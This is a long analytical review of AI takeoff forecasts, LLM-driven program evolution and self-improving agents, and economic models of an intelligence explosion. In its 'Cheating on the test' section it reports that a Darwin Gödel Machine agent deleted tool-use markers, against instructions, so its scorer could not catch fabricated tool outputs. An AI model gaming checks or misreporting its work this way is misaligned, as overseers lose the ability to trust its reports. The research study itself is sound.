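The computation needed per task also matters for a common takeoff scenario. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* discusses the idea that a swarm of human-level AI systems could overpower people through speed and coordination, even if none of them is superhuman. The scenario assumes that a developer can run a vast number of copies as soon as the first such system exists. A developer with enough computers to run 100 million copies of a system that answers immediately could run only 100,000 copies if each task took 1,000 times as much computation.

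One commenter on the post points out that no amount of thinking would let GPT-2, a 2019 model, solve the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. A preview can therefore miss abilities that need a better model. Another commenter doubts that the gains continue indefinitely, because if an expert can solve a problem in a month and someone else can't solve it in 20 years, that person probably won't solve it in 40 either.

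The need for long thinking may also limit AI less than it seems to. One commenter estimates that a large model writes about 100 tokens a second, while a person reasons at roughly one a second for eight hours a day, so the model is 300 times faster over a full day. Sixteen chips drawing 24 kilowatts can serve about 100 such conversations at once, using around one watt for each person's worth of reasoning, compared with 10 to 30 watts for a human brain. Another commenter replies that a token from a weak model is less useful than a person's thought, but that a model could think for far longer than a person and still finish first.

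The most serious objection is that logarithmic returns make a better method more valuable. If existing methods need 100 times as much computing power for the next gain, a design that is 100 times as efficient delivers that gain at once, on computers that developers already own. The computing power that thinking requires is therefore a reason to expect smooth progress from existing methods, but it doesn't limit what a new method could do. Using more computing power for thinking also brings powerful AI closer, because abilities become available before they can run efficiently.

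### What became of the 2021 forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2021, before any of these measurements existed. Christiano, who defined takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles, expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-third chance. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected ordinary economic growth until AI suddenly killed everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). World output is still growing far too slowly to settle the question.

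Christiano also blamed jumps such as AlphaGo on low investment, and expected far fewer of them once hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars went into AI. We can begin to check this now that spending has reached that scale. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. Over the same period the capabilities index rose along a nearly straight line. This supports Christiano, though the index averages dozens of tests and would hide a jump in any one of them.

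The 2026 spike in software flaws is a mild case of steady progress with a sudden effect, which Yudkowsky had warned about. He argued that a machine with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin used most of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. Some of his examples concern danger more than usefulness. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would still have reason to behave, but one that could hide all of them would not.

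The two men did make one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded the terms on LessWrong in February 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky won, although he had probably thought it unlikely too.

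The result is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's wider view. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions like this. But the bet was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, and a steady trend steeper than Christiano expected could reach it as soon as a jump would. Christiano had also given 4% to a harder version, in which an AI solves the hardest problem of the contest. Neither system solved that problem in 2025.

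A more basic objection is that none of this tests the main disagreement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die. Yudkowsky predicts an explosion once AI can do AI research well enough to improve itself, and both men expected smooth progress before that point. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees but thinks the interval could be a month or an hour, since a small change in a feedback loop can turn decline into growth.

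The objection is right that the record can't settle what happens once AI reaches human level. But the years since 2021 slightly favour Christiano's view of how AI gets there, because it predicted huge investment before any takeoff, while Yudkowsky's made few predictions about investment.

### Byrnes on a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes gives another reason why smooth progress so far may not be reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different, still undiscovered kind of AI will. He expects it to work like the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets.

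Byrnes considers today's curves of performance against computing power "just irrelevant" to such a system. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train one to human level, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He expects getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two years of calendar time. A single training run might even be enough. Self-improvement could speed this up, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

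He expects such a short stretch because a brain-like system would lack the head start that language models get from human text, so for a long time it would look useless next to them. He thinks it will be difficult for language models to go beyond what people already know. By the time a brain-like system could do valuable intellectual work, it would have solved the hard problems, and running it faster or making it larger would take it well past human level.

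The record of frontier models can test one part of this, the claim that language models will stall. Since Byrnes published the post in June 2025, the index has risen by almost 20 points and Tier 4 has gone from nearly unsolved to saturated. That makes an early stall look less likely, but his standard is much harder to meet than an exam. He wants to see an AI start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help.

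The rest of the argument is about a system that doesn't exist, so the record can't refute it, just as the earlier record of explosives couldn't rule out nuclear weapons. Reasoning models are the closest thing to a new method in these years. They brought a jump equal to several months of progress, and faster progress afterwards, but they grew out of existing language models and needed large amounts of computing power. Byrnes thinks neither will be true of the next kind of AI.

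Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first version of a brain-like system could also be slow, unreliable and expensive, as first versions often are, and then there would be a period of weak but useful systems after all. Byrnes replies that he can't think of anything that would hold such a system back for years and still let it be impressive. Language models were held back by a lack of computing power and data. His forecast of a sudden takeoff therefore depends largely on his guess about the gaming card, which nobody can check without building the system.

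## Language models that evolve computer programs

Nobody can test Byrnes's forecast without building his brain-like system, but engineers have already built systems that search for better algorithms, including ones that speed up AI training. In these systems, a language model receives a working program and writes a changed version. An automatic test runs and scores the new version. Later prompts include the better programs, so each round can build on what earlier rounds found.

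### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an early success from Google DeepMind, and applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, on a grid with three positions in each dimension. Lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest such set has four. In eight dimensions, it has 6,561 points, and the number of possible sets has about 2,000 digits. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

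FunSearch evolved a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than searching through the sets directly. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that completed a line. Each request to the model contained two earlier functions, labelled in order of their scores, and asked for the next one. To keep some variety, FunSearch ran several separate populations and regularly replaced the programs in the worst half with copies of good programs from the rest. After about a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Because the result was a short program, the researchers could read it and work out a simpler construction by hand.

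### What the scorer has to do

Suppose a good program needs 15 changes to the starting program, and the model makes any given change in one attempt out of 100. If every attempt starts from the original program, a single attempt has to make all 15 changes, which would happen about once in 10^30 attempts. If the system keeps each useful change and builds on it, it needs about 100 attempts per change, or about 1,500 in total.

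Evolving programs this way works only if partly improved programs score higher than the ones before them. Natural selection has the same limitation, but engineers can choose a scorer that gives credit for partial progress. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs would give two cylinders that almost touch the same score as two that are far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster.

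The scorer also has to be fast. At one minute per test, a million programs would take almost two years on one processor, or under five days on the 150 that FunSearch typically used. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), the method requires that people can express solutions as programs and that a computer can score them reliably.

A reliable scorer is hard to build because the search also finds the scorer's mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes needed a function to be positive everywhere but tested it only at selected points, so a function that dipped below zero between those points would pass. Their system exploited loopholes of this kind, and they concluded that such searches need carefully designed tests.

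### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a more powerful successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines and run tests that take hours. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It also does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

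AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers, called matrices. The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published one that takes 49, and that record stood for 56 years, until AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The search procedure that found it was the product of 15 successive changes. Saving one multiplication in 49 is only a 2% improvement, but the savings compound for larger matrices, which can be divided into blocks, and those into smaller blocks, with the method applied at each level. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns have six levels, so they need about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

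Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for assigning jobs to its computers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of language models it uses, by 23%. That reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of that time.

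This is a real case of reinvestment, the fourth step of the argument from search, but the gain is small. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a 1% saving would equal about five days of that growth. The saving in people's time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising such a calculation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

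A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It had also found better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory in two days, where earlier human effort had taken months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026, according to a later update to Google's announcement (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). These figures all come from Google, which had an incentive to pick the most impressive ones, so we can't infer from them what a typical attempt achieves.

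### How often AlphaEvolve beat mathematicians

The mathematical trials are more informative because they include failures. In the first, on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75%, improved on it on 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested it on 67 problems. It again matched the best known result in most cases, beat it in several and fell short in others.

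AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for an answer. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow request to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates. Programs that explored widely tended to do best early on, and programs that made fine adjustments did best later. AlphaEvolve was therefore improving the search method itself, though only for one problem at a time.

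Georgiev and colleagues also tried different models and amounts of computing on one fairly easy problem. Runs with 20 parallel processes beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but needed more requests to the model in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, so it could beat the record for a few dollars. More trials could make up for a weaker model on this problem, but on a harder one the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

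Information from people could matter as much as either. On a problem about sets of points in a plane, AlphaEvolve at first found only weak constructions. The researchers then told it that a much smaller set was possible, without saying how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately did better and eventually matched the known result. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

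They could usually set up a problem in a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Much simpler searches

If independent attempts did just as well, evolution would explain little of these results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system of the same kind, with two simple methods. One sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high-scoring ones. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

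Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that reused random earlier programs did so on six. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but AlphaEvolve had found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

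Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to only 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. A graph of the best result over time would show a plateau and then a jump caused by the researchers' reformulation.

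The claim that simple methods are enough is disputed. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that they don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area that Gideoni and colleagues tested. It also found them weaker in three areas that it tested itself, though it proposes another simple method that it describes as competitive. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a more elaborate evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems with equal budgets, so the design of the search seems to make some difference.

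A simple system can also work. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that asks a model once per round to improve the current best program and keeps no database of earlier ones. The script broke ten records for packing circles, at a total cost of $28.

### A program that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that improves its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. The DGM is named after a theoretical machine by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the DGM makes the change and then tests the result.

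The search starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, another model examines the agent's failures and suggests one improvement. The agent then edits its own code to add it, but the language model inside the agent stays the same. The new agent is tested on programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of all the working agents, any of which may become the parent of a later one.

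The archive stops the search from concentrating on the current leader. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is its test score and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores only 30% but has none gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen.

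Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two tests, SWE-bench (real software faults) and Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages). They also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
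| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change left every later agent worse off. Always building on the best agent so far worked better, but still scored about ten points lower than with the archive, as we would expect on a rugged landscape.

Self-improvement in the strict sense contributed less. When the starting agent made all the changes, the system achieved about three fifths of the full gain, but progress soon tapered off. Letting improved agents make the changes added 10 or 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3% on SWE-bench, which suggests the agents had become better at modifying themselves. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary about as much, the differences are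 unlikely to be due to chance.

The Polyglot scores in the table exaggerate the gain, because the system picked its best agent on the same 50 tasks. On the full test, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. Replacing the starting agent's language model, o3-mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score to 32.0%, slightly above what the best agent reached after 80 rounds of self-modification.

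The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point with either Claude model. Some of the changes the DGM found on Polyglot may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

The best score rose in steps, as it does in any single search. One useful step was adding a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and many later agents built on it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

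### Cheating on the test

Zhang and colleagues found no cheating in the main runs but did find it in a separate experiment. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool, and even made up the tool's output, when it had not used the tool. The researchers asked the DGM to fix this. Their scorer relied on markers that the agent's code added to its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted a false claim.

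One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scorer could no longer detect false claims. Another agent scored 1.67 honestly, so any search that ranked the two by score alone would have ranked the cheating agent higher. The scorer's code was hidden from these agents, and agents cheated more often when they could see it.

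### Do the gains stop after a cycle or two?

El Louadi (2025) claims in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has shown "modest gains over one or two cycles followed by rapid plateauing and convergence". His example is OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose gains he says level off after two to four additional reasoning steps. But those steps are part of answering a question and leave the model unchanged, so they aren't cycles of self-improvement.

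The DGM contradicts the claim as he states it. Its score on SWE-bench rose to two and a half times the starting level, and its best agent appeared after round 56. That agent was the product of at least three successive changes, though not 56, because many of the agents were siblings. AlphaEvolve's matrix result needed 15 successive changes, but AlphaEvolve was not modifying itself.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, which is that gains level off when some fixed part of the system becomes the limit. In the DGM comparison, that part was the agent that makes the changes. In the work of Gideoni and colleagues, it was the formulation of the problem. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and a single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks. El Louadi also argues that people still choose the space of candidates, the scorer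 and the ways of making changes, and Gideoni and colleagues largely agree.

Newer systems loosen some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are, so an agent with a low score can still be valuable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces the changes and have improved in several fields. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which trains the language model itself during the search.

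Letting a system change its own scorer is harder. The agent that removed the markers had in effect done this, and its perfect score no longer measured what the researchers wanted. A system that could change its scorer would need an independent check on whether its new plans were better.

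## AI systems that do AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around its language model but did not change the model itself. Making a better model takes far more work. Someone has to think of an improvement, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and train the new version. If AI systems did all of this, each improvement would also make them better at finding the next one. Good was sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, and Yudkowsky thought it depended on k, the return on reinvested thinking. Economists have since replaced k with quantities they can try to measure.

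### A growth model with one unknown

In this debate, software means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its design, training method and data. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed set of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the returns to this kind of search with a number r. It is the number of times A doubles when Q, all the research done so far, doubles once. If both start at 1, then

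A = Q^r

If AI does all the research and nobody adds computers, the amount of research done each month is proportional to A, so Q grows at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and all the doublings together, however many there are, fit within about nine times the length of the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

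The table shows the level of software if the first doubling takes one month.

| Months after AI takes over the research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 21 | 64 | 590 |
| 8 | 40 | 256 | 236,000 |

After three months, the runaway case is less than twice as far along as the one that fizzles, so early measurements might not tell them apart. The last column reaches infinity soon after nine months, which can't happen because r must fall as software approaches the limit of what the hardware can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

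Even in the runaway case, growth has no jump. With r = 1.2, the level after t months is 1/(1 − t/9.17)^6, which rises smoothly as t approaches 9.17. Forethought also assumes a long series of ordinary improvements. The model therefore supports the claim that growth could be fast while remaining continuous, but it doesn't support the claim that one advance will break the trend.

A fizzle could also be fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought guesses that this is similar to AI's recent yearly improvement from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

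The one-month figure is a guess. Forethought put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months in 2025, with people doing the research. A company with enough computers to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected that number to reach millions within a few years. That much extra labour might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But if the first systems that match human experts need to think for a very long time, even ten million copies might do the work of only a few thousand people.

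### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought compares a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year for computer algorithms in general with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. That gives r = 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions are questionable.

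*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several more careful estimates and adds a new one based on the cost of running language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate by Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
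| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Felten's argument lacked a comparison between progress and the research that produced it. The chess figure provides one, so it doesn't depend on how we interpret a straight line in Elo. It suggests that returns in chess programming diminish too steeply to sustain an explosion. Most of the other central estimates are a little above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Most of the data are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

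Forethought thinks such estimates could be too low, because they measure how efficiently a system does an old task and miss most of the value of new abilities. Gains from better training methods also combine with gains from better ways of using a trained model. Each effect could up to double r, so Forethought's best guess is between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly.

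### Computers for experiments and time for training

AI researchers find out whether an idea works mainly by trying it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of computers stayed the same, a million AI systems doing this research might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

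How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates, as Tadepalli summarises them, ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or twice both.

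Forethought gives several reasons to think that the shortage of computers would slow an explosion without preventing it. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And the AI systems doing the research could spend more effort on choosing experiments, finding bugs before a run starts and stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear.

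But fixed hardware could also make good ideas run out faster. Each increase in computing power has let researchers try methods that only work at the new scale, and they may have found the easy improvements at each scale soon after reaching it. Without new scales to explore, the remaining ideas could be much harder to find. Past data provide little evidence about this, because computing power has kept growing throughout.

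Training a leading model may also take several months, and an improvement to the training method helps with research only when the new model is ready. Developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still train a better model with ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

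The growth model above assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, each trip around the loop takes some time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that if it never falls below some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Software therefore can't become infinitely good by then, however much each trip adds.

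That can happen only if the generation time shrinks quickly enough. If successive trips take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so software never reaches infinity. If each trip takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example of ever faster computers, infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. Software would then go to infinity even if each trip added only a fixed amount.

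Unlike Felten's result, this one also holds on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some measures could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If METR's time horizon did, it would mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses.

Ord thinks generation times will reach a floor. A system can rewrite the instructions around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon. If each trip around the loop multiplied the level of software by the same factor, growth would speed up while AI took over the research and the loop got shorter, then settle into a faster exponential and eventually level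 off. Growth can also keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. If the monthly growth rate started at 10% and rose by ten percentage points each month, software would eventually outgrow any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

### The tasks that people still do

The growth model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The growth model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

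Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks and tracks two quantities: the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. If AI could do its own tasks instantly and for free, total research output would still be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people could produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, every task is indispensable, and automating 90% of them raises output at most tenfold. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. With half the tasks automated, the limits are 2 and about 6.

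As AI automates more tasks, it also needs to become more efficient, because doing twice as many tasks on the same computers leaves half as much computing power for each. An explosion therefore requires both automation and efficiency to improve fast enough, and very rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

There is no public list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The lengths of METR's tasks roughly follow a Pareto tail, with a central estimate of 1.31 for the exponent. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power.

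This gives two versions of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 3.45 for the automated share and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both are high enough, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Only the automated share grows too slowly | 7% |
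| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more useful finding is that the outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

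Estimates of how quickly AI becomes more efficient differ widely. One, based on the falling price of openly available models that reach a given score on a science test, is that the computing needed to run a model with that score falls by more than two-thirds each year. Another, which counts only training improvements that help equally at every scale, is that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was just 2.6-fold.

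How long a research task takes a person is also a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A researcher may need only a minute to decide which of two projects to abandon, so the model counts that decision as easy. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. AI might become much better than any person at choosing what to investigate, but the model treats this only as doing an existing task more efficiently, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should.

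### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be above 1:

- The return to research, which is the same ratio as r. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes it 1.
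- The effect of better software on capability. They estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points whenever software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72 (the mathematical constant e).
- The effect of capability on research, meaning how much one more point on the index raises research productivity.

With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. On these figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index and makes research about one and a half times as productive, but research must become twice as productive for the loop to sustain itself.

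They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, although AI's effect on research appears to be growing. But this conclusion depends on the value of r. With the central estimate for language models, 1.89, the requirement falls to about 8% per point, so the current 9% would be enough. With the chess estimate, it rises to about 19%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that made total effort grow much faster than software, the return to research would be below 1 and the requirement would be higher.

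In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the product passed 1, the acceleration might not last. Suppose a system spends half its computing on one calculation and half on another, and AI can improve only the first. Progress may speed up for a while, but even if the first calculation took no computing at all, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve, which sped up only a small part of Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They also expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the results, so it might get much better at making programs faster without a similar gain in the rest of the economy.

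Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to improve AI further. This loop is slower, and the 15% figure leaves it out, so the growth of AI could sustain itself at a somewhat lower figure if investors and customers keep paying for more hardware.

### What the laboratories have measured

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the speed-up of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They note that AI companies are best placed to measure it. Several have begun to publish figures, but most of these show how much the companies use AI, which is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up research.

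Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's AI development, but that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That figure may overstate the increase in progress, since AI can write long programs that add little.

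Productivity surveys give smaller numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done with AI, and Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues find these self-reports hard to interpret, but think the upward trend is clear.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure closer to the automated share in Tadepalli's model. The company sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how much of it AI did. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, so an independent check would be valuable.

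Steady growth in Claude's role could produce this apparently sudden rise, because a task counts only once that role passes a threshold. All-or-nothing test scores can jump for the same reason. The effect on the pace of research could also be modest. If the work that Claude leads took no staff time and everything else took as long as before, the same people could do about 35% more work.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. So a single new model may have changed researchers' habits within weeks, although the chart doesn't show what the spending produced.

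The results of that work are less dramatic. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no upward trend. On other tests, Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

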